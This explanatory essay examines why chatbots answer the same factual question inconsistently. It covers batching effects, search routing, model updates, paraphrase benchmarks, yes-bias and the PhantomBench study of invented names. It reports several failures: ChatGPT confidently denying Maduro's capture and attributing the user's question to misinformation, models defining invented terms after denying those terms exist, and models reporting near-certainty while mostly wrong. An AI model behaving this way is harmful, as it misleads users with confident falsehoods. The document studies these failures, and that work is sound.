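The trouble starts when computers round numbers. They store only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but if it does the subtraction first, it returns 0.1.

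The last digits of a user's logits can change with the number of other people using the chatbot at that moment. Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the graphics chip adds numbers. People often attribute the variation to the chip's thousands of small processors, which may finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines found this explanation incomplete, since a chip that repeats exactly the same calculation for a language model normally gets exactly the same result.

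Thinking Machines prompted Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts matched. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26, which helps explain why not all companies do this.

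Some services let users fix the "seed", the number that starts the random number generator. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this makes the random draws repeatable but does not change the batch effects.

For a one-word answer, batch effects matter only when the model is very nearly undecided. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared 32,640 next-token choices by a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with the text processed alone and in a batch of 32. In the float16 number format, the top token changed 62 times, always where the two leading logits had been less than 0.05 apart. Bfloat16, a coarser format in common use, produced larger shifts. The top token changed 320 times, about 1% of the total, and 99.9% of the shifts in the gap between the two leading logits were at most 0.375. A gap of 0.4 is just above that, so batching would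 very rarely turn a yes with that gap into a no.

The same measurement on a large commercial model would be useful. Fu and colleagues found similar amounts of numerical variation in versions of Google's Gemma 3 ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, so size may not matter much, but they ran each model on a single chip. Testers can also miss the problem if they try only one text length. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's trials, batching shifted about 55% of the gaps when the text was 256 tokens long and none when it was 512.

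Above temperature 0, numerical variation slightly changes the odds of each draw. If batching raises a gap of 0.4 to 0.5, the yes-rate at temperature 1 goes from 60% to 62%. Raising a gap of 4 by the same amount changes the yes-rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. Fu and colleagues likewise measured noticeable effects on probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and hardly any near 0 or 1. For a yes-or-no question, the random draw therefore causes far more disagreement than numerical variation does.

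### Reasoning before the answer

A model that reasons in writing may generate thousands of tokens before it answers, and two sessions can diverge at any of them. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested small reasoning models, among others. In bfloat16, the probability of the most likely token typically varied by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points between runs. That is a tiny difference for one token, but a long chain of reasoning has many points at which it could change the outcome. At ordinary temperatures, random sampling adds far more variation.

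This can make a model look certain in every session and still give opposite answers in different sessions. Suppose that in half of all sessions the reasoning brings up a real conference with a similar name, after which the model answers yes with probability 0.95. In the other half, the reasoning focuses on how unfamiliar the name is, and the probability of yes is 0.05. Just before the final word, the gap is nearly 3 in one direction or the other, but the overall yes-rate is 50%. Measuring the gap at the last step would miss this uncertainty because the reasoning has already settled the answer by then.

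People could disagree about whether this counts as mere chance. A person who thinks about a hard question on two occasions may also reach two different conclusions, and nobody would call that a slip of the tongue. A model that contradicts itself because someone rephrased the question is unstable in a different way, and a test should distinguish the two.

### Whether a search ran

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, on 3 January 2026. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time that day, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots why the US had invaded Venezuela and captured him. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes ChatGPT's reply: "That didn't happen." The reply also stated that Maduro was still in power and attributed the user's confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation. Perplexity, an AI search engine, also rejected the premise.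 According to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake.

Two days later, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked ChatGPT the same question. This time it searched the web and confirmed the capture. The capture happened before both sessions, so the correct answer was the same each time.

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior". This version of ChatGPT had a training cutoff of September 2024, so its weights could contain nothing about the raid. The Tow Center disagreed in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026). If the cutoff explained the errors, it argued, every answer would have been out of date. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the likelier cause is inconsistent decisions about when to search. Searches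 cost money and take time, and chatbots use automated routing to decide which questions need one. The companies don't disclose how this routing works.

Both accounts seem right about part of the case. The cutoff explains why ChatGPT had no information about the capture when it didn't search, and the routing explains why the answer changed. But the Tow Center's evidence is thin. It consists of two sessions that different people ran two days apart, and the news coverage in between could have affected both the routing and the results. A commenter on Slashdot reported getting up-to-date answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot on the afternoon of the raid. If that is accurate, the change took hours rather than days.

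Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted less computing power to it, which could have left the answer based on old data. Outsiders can't check this, but if it is true, the fault began with the software that sorts incoming questions, and the denial is poor evidence of what the language model believed.

The Maduro flip looks like the difference between someone who hasn't seen the news and someone who has, but the first answer was oddly firm. A person just back from a long trip would more likely say "not that I've heard". ChatGPT denied the event as if its absence from the training text proved that nothing had happened, even though that text stopped more than a year earlier.

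Other studies have since measured when chatbots choose to search. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, wrote 200 questions about news from two days in November 2025 and 200 about general knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for about nine in ten of the news questions and only 1% of the general-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched for 20% of the news questions, but when it did search, it got 38 out of 39 right.

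Part of this selectivity came from the wording. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched 98–99% of the time when a news question contained a year or a word such as "recent", and 77–82% of the time when it didn't. "Is there a conference called Methods in Intelligent Human?" has no such cue. Adding "this year" might trigger a search, and a tester who didn't notice the search would think the new wording had helped the model remember something. The study ran each question only once per model, so it can't show how often the same wording leads to a search in one session but not in the next.

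How often a chatbot searches the web depends heavily on which model it uses. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. To test whether hidden instructions were responsible, the researchers gave the older o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat. Its searches fell from 634 to 478, which was still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat's. The instructions therefore had an effect, but most of the difference came from the models themselves.

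### What a search finds

Two sessions that both search may still read different pages. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, ran 80 queries through ChatGPT 20 times each under two of its model settings. Of all the pages that came up for a query, 41–45% appeared in only one of the 20 runs. Any two runs of the same query shared about 30% of the pages found by either. One reason may be that ChatGPT writes its own search query. In the runs where Jiang and colleagues could see that search query, it never exactly matched the user's words under either setting.

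Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, compared the sources that four AI search services cited for Swiss consumer questions. From one day to the next, the average overlap was between 34% and 42%, depending on the subject. When they repeated the questions within 24 hours, it was between 32% and 43%. Waiting a day made almost no difference, which suggests that most of the short-term variation comes from chance within the search system rather than from changes on the web.

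Real changes accumulate over longer periods. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) examined why AI services cite some pages of a website more than others. Within a two-week period, 63–67% of that variation was repeatable. For ChatGPT, only 40% of it still held two weeks later, and 14% after ten weeks. Contradictory answers given an hour apart may therefore have a different cause from those given in March and June, even if the model searched every time.

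None of these studies tested questions about whether something exists, and different pages can lead to the same answer. On 5 January any major news site would have confirmed that Maduro had been captured. A small workshop may have only one page, and then the answer depends on whether the search finds it. Results vary even more when the task is open-ended. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) gave the same prompt ten times to an agent that searches at length and writes a report. The median overlap between two runs was about 1% for the pages cited and about 12% for the organisations, people and other named things mentioned.

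### Changes to the model

Two answers under one product name may come from different models. Jiang and colleagues planned to test four ChatGPT settings, but two disappeared from the service before the runs were complete. Those withdrawals were visible, whereas OpenAI can update a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a test in which Kirgis and co-workers studied ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

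Chauvin and colleagues looked for unannounced changes on a larger scale. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services from ten providers and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. Batching makes these probabilities fluctuate slightly, so they looked for lasting jumps well beyond the usual range. They found 37 suspected changes, none in OpenAI's 19 services. Of these, 34 were in open models, whose weights anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same. When they asked some of the providers about the changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply.

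The method can detect a single step of additional training on a small model, but it can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. It also can't show whether any change reversed an answer to a factual question. It does show that a provider may alter a service during a test without telling anyone.

Hidden instructions can change too. In 2025, altered instructions reached users of Grok on the social network X in three incidents. xAI, which develops Grok, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a faulty update. If a chatbot's instructions change from "answer briefly" to "express doubt when unsure", its answer about an obscure conference may change even though its weights are the same.

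### Separating chance from wording

Suppose a tester has accounted for searches and model updates, and has collected yes-or-no answers to two wordings of the same question about whether something exists. Some of the disagreement among the answers will be due to chance and some to the wording. A standard statistical method estimates how much is due to each.

Count each yes as 1 and each no as 0. The variance of the answers, a measure of how much they are spread out, is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall yes-rate. It is 0 when every answer is the same and 0.25 when the answers split evenly. If each wording gets the same number of askings, then

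total variance = average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) + variance of the *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the yes-rate for wording *i*. The first term is the variance within wordings, which remains when the tester repeats the same words. The second is the variance between wordings.

For example, if one wording has a yes-rate of 0.9 and the other 0.2, the overall rate is 0.55 and the total variance is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. The variances within the wordings are 0.09 and 0.16, which average 0.125. Each rate is 0.35 from the overall rate, so the variance between wordings is 0.35² = 0.1225. Chance and wording therefore contribute almost equally to the total variance.

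The overall yes-rate can't reveal this. All three models below answer yes 55% of the time:

| Yes-rates for the two wordings | Total variance | Within wordings | Between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.2475 | 0.125 | 0.1225 |
| 1 and 0.1 | 0.2475 | 0.045 | 0.2025 |

In the first row, rephrasing the question makes no difference, and every flip comes from something that varies even when the wording stays the same. In the last row, the answer depends mostly on how the tester words the question. This second pattern is harder to dismiss as noise, and it is the one that casts doubt on a single underlying belief.

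The split between wording and chance also depends on the temperature. If the answers are single words, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 moves yes-rates of 0.9 and 0.2 to about 0.99 and 0.06. The share of the variance due to wording then rises from 49% to 86%, with the same model and the same two questions, so a study's reported share can't be interpreted without the temperature. The number of repetitions also matters. A tester who asks each wording only once will find no variance within wordings and attribute all of the disagreement to the wording.

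### A test that changes one thing at a time

The variance split can't separate causes that the tester has let vary together. If the tester uses one wording only in March and the other only in April, a model update between the two will look like an effect of wording. A better test starts from a fixed set-up and changes one thing at a time.

The set-up could be a dated version of a model, reached through a programming interface instead of an app, with the tester's own instructions, search turned off and a temperature of 1. The tester asks the question in 20 new sessions and then makes these changes:

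| Change | What to keep fixed | What a different yes-rate or spread would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Set the temperature to 0 | Wording, model, search off | The random draws caused the spread that disappears; batching may account for what is left |
| Turn written reasoning off, if the model allows it | Wording, temperature, search off | The reasoning was leading to different verdicts |
| Turn search on and record each query and page | Wording, model, temperature | Retrieval drift, if the answers follow the pages |
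| Reword the question | Model, temperature, search off | Wording-dependent recall, or another effect of phrasing |
| Repeat everything some weeks later | All of the settings | A change to the model or to the service |

Asking the wordings in a random order spreads the effect of any change in the service evenly across them. A few control questions with obvious answers also help. So does the one-letter check by Chauvin and colleagues, but it only works if a service reveals its token probabilities, and only about a quarter of the services they tried did. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for checking which brands chatbots recommend, includes statistical tests for drift between earlier and later answers. These tests would work just as well for questions about conferences.

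Changing one thing at a time misses effects that appear only in combination. For example, rewording a question may matter only when search is on, because the new words trigger a search. To catch this, the tester can run both wordings with search on and with search off, which makes four groups of sessions. If the yes-rates differ only with search on, the wording affected the search. Pasting the same saved pages into every session removes differences in what the search found.

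A model that gives the same answer in every session may still sometimes give the opposite one. Suppose the model answers no in all 20 sessions. If its true rate of answering yes is *q*, the chance of 20 noes in a row is (1 − *q*)²⁰. For *q* = 0.14 this is about 5%, so by the usual 5% standard the 20 answers rule out only yes-rates above about 14%. (Dividing 3 by the number of sessions approximates this limit well.) A model with a yes-rate of 14% would contradict itself in about a quarter of all pairs of sessions. Lowering the limit to 5% takes about 60 identical answers, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300.

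The calculation assumes that each session is an independent draw. At temperature 0 the sessions aren't independent, because the software picks the most likely token every time. After the first "no", another 19 add very little evidence.

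## Tests that ask the same question in different words

A model could deny in 300 sessions that there is a conference called Methods in Intelligent Human, then say yes when asked whether "Methods in Intelligent Human" is the name of a conference. Repeating one wording can't reveal this contradiction, so researchers build consistency benchmarks. They take questions with known answers, paraphrase each one several times, ask a model each version separately, and count how often the answers match.

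An early paper, *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021), used 328 fill-in-the-blank sentences about 38 kinds of fact to check whether models completed equivalent sentences in the same way. All the models did poorly, although the results varied a lot between kinds of fact.

A model may look inconsistent when it isn't, either because a paraphrase changes the meaning or because the model doesn't recognise that two wordings are equivalent. Someone who doesn't know that the morning star and the evening star are both Venus may well answer questions about them differently. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, dealt with this by having GPT-3.5 write the paraphrases and translations itself. It should then have treated them as equivalent, but its answers still often differed.

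### How often the wording changes the answer

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on four benchmarks in *Same Question, Different Answers*. SimpleQA contains short factual questions, TruthfulQA contains factual questions about common misconceptions, and GSM8K and MATH-500 contain maths problems. The models ranged from the tiny Qwen-3 0.6B to GPT-4.1, so none is close to the strongest models of December 2026.

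The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to write the paraphrases and discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to check whether each remaining paraphrase made exactly the same request as the original, and a smaller model to check that the two implied each other. Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks on 92–98% of them, depending on the benchmark. The tested models always output the most likely next token, so random sampling could not have caused the differences.

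Average accuracy usually changed by 0 to 5 percentage points between the original questions and the paraphrases. The answers to individual questions changed far more. For up to 23% of questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across the wordings. Up to 47% of the sets of wordings contained at least two different grades. Both maximums came from small Qwen-3 models. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 14% and 30% on SimpleQA, and 9% and 21% on TruthfulQA.

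Averages hide these changes because gains and losses cancel out. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 1.7B got 16.9% of the questions right in their original wording and 16.9% by majority vote across the wordings, but the two grades differed for 23% of the questions. Faghih and colleagues graded factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and only about half of these differences were between correct and one of the other two grades. The rest were between incorrect and not attempted. This distinction matters for existence questions because "no" and "I don't know" don't contradict each other.

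Faulty paraphrases could also account for some of the conflicts. On SimpleQA, the reviewers disagreed with the automatic checks about 3% of the time. If that means 3% of paraphrases ask something slightly different, about 22% of sets of eight would contain at least one. Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis using only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. The share of questions on which the original grade differed from the majority fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but hardly changed for the weakest models. So bad paraphrases may cause a substantial part of the apparent inconsistency in strong models, at least in maths.

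Larger models were generally more consistent, and reasoning before answering helped on average. On SimpleQA, though, reasoning made the three largest Qwen-3 models less consistent. For the 32B version, the original grade differed from the majority grade 21% of the time with reasoning, up from 15% without it. This is probably because reasoning can help a model work out an answer but can't supply an obscure fact that isn't already in its weights.

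Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, also found that models gave two or more different answers to 15–30% of multiple-choice questions when the wording varied. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, tested the newer GPT-5 on factual questions that it had first answered correctly. On one set, SimpleQuestions, it answered about 10% wrong when they were paraphrased once, and about 25% wrong in at least one of five paraphrases. The researchers had trained the program that wrote these paraphrases to cause errors, so ordinary users would probably see fewer failures.

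### What one correct answer shows

Faghih and colleagues also measure the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one wording, which they take to approximate the most it knows, and the share that it gets right in every wording. They call the difference the reliability gap. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 got 49% of questions right in at least one wording and 25% right in every wording, a gap of 24 percentage points.

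They infer that a model which answers correctly in at least one wording has latent knowledge of the answer, meaning that it holds the information even if most of its answers don't express it. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely when there are many possible answers. For example, a model that knew only that the capital of France is a city would have thousands to choose from.

This argument fails for yes-or-no questions. If a model guesses correctly with probability *g* in each of *k* wordings, independently each time, then

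*P*(right at least once) = 1 − (1 − *g*)^*k*

Answering by coin toss gives *g* = 0.5, so with eight wordings, at least one answer is right 99.6% of the time and all eight are right 0.4% of the time. The table shows these figures alongside some that Faghih and colleagues measured.

| Source of the answers | Right in the original wording | Right in any wording | Right in all wordings | Gap in points |
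|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA | 38.3% | 49.2% | 25.0% | 24.2 |
| GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 85.7% | 58.5% | 27.2 |
| Qwen-3 32B with reasoning on TruthfulQA | 81.8% | 87.6% | 69.8% | 17.8 |
| Coin tosses on yes-or-no questions, eight wordings | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% | 99.2 |

Coin flips would therefore seem to show more latent knowledge than any of the models' answers. If a model answers yes to one of eight wordings of "Is there a conference called Methods in Intelligent Human?" and no to the other seven, that one yes is very weak evidence that the model knew about the conference, even if the conference is real.

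Guessing can also succeed on open questions when there are few plausible answers. A model that knows roughly when a conference started might guess at random among 20 years, and in ten independent guesses it would name the right one at least once about 40% of the time. Whether the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one is therefore more informative than whether it comes up at all. If four of ten wordings produce the correct year and the other six produce six different years, a better explanation than luck is that the model recalls the year with some wordings and not others.

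Faghih and colleagues also tried to recover latent knowledge by having models paraphrase a question before answering it. On a subset of SimpleQA, this raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models. GPT-4.1 went from 39.4% to 41.8% with almost no increase in wrong answers, which fits the idea that paraphrasing recovers latent knowledge. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer far less often. The share of its attempted answers that were correct fell from 19% to 15%, so much of its improvement could have come from guessing more.

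### Adding a sentence that should make no difference

Researchers can also keep the wording of a question the same and change the text before it. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) use the term "cross-contextual consistency" for how stable a model's answers are when the preceding text changes. For example, they asked which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, first on its own and then after a sentence saying that artists can release EPs at any time in their careers. The added sentence is on topic but gives no hint of the answer.

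For each question, Wu and colleagues collected 30 answers without an added sentence and 30 with one, at temperature 1, and measured how different the two sets were. The score is 1 minus that difference, on a scale from 0 to 1. The idea is that a model is more like a mixture of views, each with its own probability, than like a person with one coherent view, and that a change of context can bring out a different view.

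They tested whether this score predicts correct answers on six benchmarks, using 16 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their main measure was, roughly, the chance that a question the model gets right has a higher score than one it gets wrong, which is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. They compared the score with repeated sampling (how often the answers agree when the prompt stays the same), agreement between paraphrases, and the confidence that models report when asked.

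| Method | SimpleQA | Maths word problems (SVAMP) | High school statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-contextual consistency | 0.823 | 0.917 | 0.597 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.792 | 0.861 | 0.577 |
| Agreement between paraphrases | 0.773 | 0.841 | 0.547 |
| Self-reported confidence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.496 |

Self-reported confidence was close to useless. On SimpleQA it differed from the models' accuracy by 0.78 on average, compared with 0.39 for repeated sampling and 0.17 for cross-contextual consistency. Models that were nearly always wrong still reported near-certainty. A tester deciding whether to trust a model's description of a conference would therefore learn much more from asking several times than from asking how sure it is.

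The advantage over repeated sampling is smaller, and it doesn't hold for every model. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, repeated sampling did slightly better, at 0.762 against 0.742. None of the methods was much use for the statistics questions, many of which the models consistently got wrong.

The method has a weakness on plain yes-or-no questions, which none of the six benchmarks contain. It measures whether the distribution of answers changes, so a model that answers yes at random half the time, both with and without the added sentence, would score close to 1. For existence questions, testers would need to report the yes-rate as well as the score.

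### Agreement by chance

Two wordings can produce matching answers even if the model ignores what they are about. Suppose a tester asks about 100 names in two wordings, and a model says yes to 90 names each time. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, they would still match for about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the names. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

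If this model's answers match for 85% of the names, κ is only 0.03 / 0.18 = 0.17. For a model that says yes to half the names in each wording, chance agreement is 50%, so the same 85% gives a κ of 0.70. If a model always says yes, observed and chance agreement are both 100%, so κ is undefined (0/0), which is reasonable because such answers contain no information about the names.

A benchmark of existence questions therefore needs both real and invented names, ideally in similar numbers. Testers should also be careful when comparing the consistency of models with different accuracy. If a model is right 95% of the time and its errors on the two wordings are independent, its two answers will be both right or both wrong about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for a model that is right half the time. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024)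 plots consistency against accuracy, with reference curves showing how much of the variation is due to paraphrasing. Kappa can't separate the effect of wording from that of random draws. Testers need to ask each wording repeatedly and use the variance split to do that.

### Opposite questions and a bias towards yes

If a yes to every paraphrase means that the conference exists, the test can't distinguish a model that thinks it exists from one that tends to say yes. Testers can get around this by also asking the opposite question. If a model says yes 80% of the time to both "Does Methods in Intelligent Human exist?" and "Is Methods in Intelligent Human made up?", its answers look like fairly firm beliefs both that the conference exists and that it doesn't.

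If *a* is the yes-rate for "exists" and *b* the yes-rate for "made up", simple averages separate the two influences:

share of answers implying existence = (*a* + 1 − *b*) / 2

bias towards yes = (*a* + *b* − 1) / 2

For this model, the share is (0.8 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.5 and the bias is (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) / 2 = 0.3. Half of its answers imply that the conference exists and half imply that it doesn't, but the model says yes 30 percentage points more often than it would without the bias. A model with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.2 says yes to the first question equally often but has no bias, and 80% of its answers imply that the conference exists.

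These averages assume that the bias adds the same amount to both rates, which can't hold when a rate is already near 100%. An alternative is to assume that it adds the same amount to the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no". With *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.55, simple averaging gives 0.70 and the logit method gives 0.80. Neither number is necessarily the model's credence. A result of 0.5 could come from a model that has weighed evidence on both sides or from one that has no evidence.

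Recent measurements suggest that such biases are common, though their direction varies between models. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models short reasoning problems in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. In a typical problem, they told the model that someone will probably be at a party, then asked either whether it is true or whether it is false that the person might be there. Most models leaned towards one answer whatever the logic required, some towards yes and others towards no.

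Hasan and colleagues scored each model by the lower of two accuracies, one on questions whose right answer is yes and one on questions whose right answer is no, because an average can hide a bias toward one answer. A model that always answers yes gets 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, so its score is 0. Only 9 of the 29 models did better than random guessing. The questions were logic problems, so the result doesn't show how large the bias would be for questions about existence, but the same scoring method would work for a mixture of real and invented names.

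In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models to judge legal texts under several wordings, such as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun found that in English the models tended to answer "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing, but found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

The English counts for the "disagree" wording seem to support a different conclusion. Answering no to that question means accepting the first option, such as "valid". When offered both options neutrally, Llama-3.1-8B chose the first for 2,915 of 3,394 texts, so a consistent model would have answered no to the "disagree" question about 2,900 times. Llama did so only 1,390 times. Braun compares the 1,390 with the 479 times the model chose the second option, which makes "no" answers look unusually frequent.

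For the "agree" and "disagree" questions, the bias formula gives a bias towards yes of 0.10 to 0.15 for four of the models and almost none for GPT-4o. All five accepted the first option less often under both wordings than when they saw the two options side by side. That looks like a tendency to reject whatever statement the question contains, which is different from a preference for the word "no".

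For existence questions, these two tendencies could be confused, because "Does it exist?" and "Is it made up?" contain opposite statements. A tester can separate them by asking whether it is true that the conference exists, false that it exists, true that it is made up, and false that it is made up. Of the four answers that imply the conference exists, two are "yes" and two are "no". Two of them also accept the statement in the question, and two reject it. Averaging over all four questions therefore balances out both tendencies.

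The exact wording still affects the answers. Hasan and colleagues found that accuracy could differ by up to 64 percentage points depending on how a question expressed a negative, for example with "incorrect" or "not correct". A model may also answer yes to two opposite questions because it misses the reversal, so testers should include some questions with obvious answers. If a model answers yes both when asked whether Paris exists and when asked whether it is made up, it either misread a question or has a strong bias towards yes. Its answers about obscure conferences aren't worth interpreting until the tester finds out which.

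Two questions that look like opposites can have the same correct answer. A model can correctly answer no to both "Does Czechoslovakia exist?" and "Is Czechoslovakia made up?", because the country was real but no longer exists. Asking "Has there ever been a conference with this name?" avoids the problem. People who ask whether something is made up also usually have a reason to doubt it, so a model that takes this into account could reasonably treat it as slightly more likely to be made up.

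### Consistent answers without truth or belief

A model can be consistent and wrong. Ohmer and colleagues illustrate this with a model that names Marrakesh, rather than Rabat, as the capital of Morocco in both English and German. Wu and colleagues found many questions, particularly in statistics, on which models kept the same wrong answer whatever sentence came first. Some consistency measures give such models a good score. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, measures how much a model's accuracy on a question varies between paraphrases, and the accuracy of a model that is wrong every time doesn't vary.

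A consistent error might still be a belief, since people believe false things too. If a model answered that the seahorse emoji exists however the question was worded, and denied that it was made up, that would be better evidence of a belief than inconsistent answers that were right more often.

But consistency doesn't require belief, since an encyclopedia is consistent too, and a model's consistency may simply come from training. Yu and colleagues found that extra training on their paraphrases made a model's correct answers more stable, but this need not change how the model uses the same facts elsewhere.

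Consistent denials may show only that the model doesn't recognise the name. A model that answers no whenever a name is unfamiliar would deny that Methods in Intelligent Human exists, however the question is worded, but it would deny the existence of a small, real workshop just as consistently.

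## Denying that a thing exists, then describing it

A model may deny that a conference called Methods in Intelligent Human exists, however the question is worded, and still describe the conference when someone asks what it covers. Tests that only paraphrase the first question miss this contradiction, because asking what the conference covers is a different question, one that presupposes the conference exists. Jung and Gonen built PhantomBench, the benchmark the conference's name comes from, to compare how models respond to both kinds of question.

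### Invented names and four kinds of question

PhantomBench contains 62,411 names. Of these, 25,510 are for supposed events, places and creative works, which Jung and Gonen call entities. The other 36,901 are technical terms from medicine, science and law. A program makes each term by replacing half the words in a real one with words from other terms or with blends of two words. For example, it blends "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry".

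Gaps in the Dolma text collection weaken Jung and Gonen's check for real names, and so does its reliance on exact phrases. For example, "levamisole dermatitis" passed the check, but levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is a real skin inflammation, so patients may well have the condition even if the phrase never appears in Dolma.

The benchmark includes questions about a name's existence ("Is there anything called X?"), meaning ("What does X mean?"), date ("When was X first introduced?") and place ("Where did X take place?"). The first is a direct question. The other three are presupposing questions, though asking what a phrase means presupposes less than asking when an event happened.

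Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply abstained or gave information about the named thing as if it existed, without sufficient caveats. On a sample of 120 replies, it agreed with four human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. Jung and Gonen report the share of replies that did not abstain. When the name is invented, those replies are unfounded.

They tested 21 models. Six widely used open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about the whole benchmark. The others, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, larger versions of Llama and Qwen, and models that reason before answering, were asked about subsets of about a thousand names. All 21 are well behind the strongest models of December 2026.

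### How large the gap is

The six open models gave unfounded answers to 16.2% of the existence questions and 33.4% of the meaning questions. The rates for dates and places were about 22% and 29%. Gemma 3 12B raises all of these averages, but without it the rates for existence and meaning are still about 10% and 23%. Gemma 3 12B, which described Methods in Intelligent Human, accepted 60% of the invented conferences when asked directly whether they existed, and explained 89% of them when asked what they were.

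These percentages don't yet show that a model contradicted itself about any particular name. For that, the two sets of answers have to overlap. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unfounded answers about 2.83% of terms when asked whether they existed and about 35.00% when asked what they meant. The subset contained 1,060 terms, so these rates correspond to 30 and 371 terms. Suppose that both questions covered the same terms, as the whole numbers suggest. Even if all 30 terms that Gemini accepted as real were among the 371 it defined, 341 would remain that it defined after abstaining on their existence. In general,

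share abstained on but defined ≥ share defined − share accepted as real

which here gives 35.00% − 2.83% = 32.17%. The share can't be more than 35%, so the estimate is quite precise. Jung and Gonen ran Gemini at temperature 0, so random draws can't explain a gap of this size.

Other models show different patterns. The table gives the percentage of unfounded answers for each kind of question.

| Model | Names | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
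|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Terms | 2.8 | 35.0 | 2.3 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Entities | 29.3 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 36.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | Terms | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | Entities | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Terms | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Entities | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |

GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, has the widest gap. By the same reasoning, it must have given a location for about three quarters of the invented entities after abstaining on whether they existed. Gemini 2.5 Pro has almost no gap between existence and meaning for entities, though its answers about individual entities could still conflict, because the two rates could come from different names. Llama 3.1 8B reverses the pattern for dates, accepting 14.3% of the invented terms as real but giving a date for only 0.9%.

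Larger models don't reliably show a smaller gap. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model accepted fewer terms than the 8-billion-parameter one when asked directly (11% versus 14%), but defined nearly twice as many (51% versus 26%).

### When the two answers are compatible

Gemini may not have flipped on all 341 terms, because the abstentions include expressions of doubt as well as denials. Some of the existence questions were also about the model rather than the world, such as "Have you heard of the term X?" A model can correctly answer no to that question even if the term is real.

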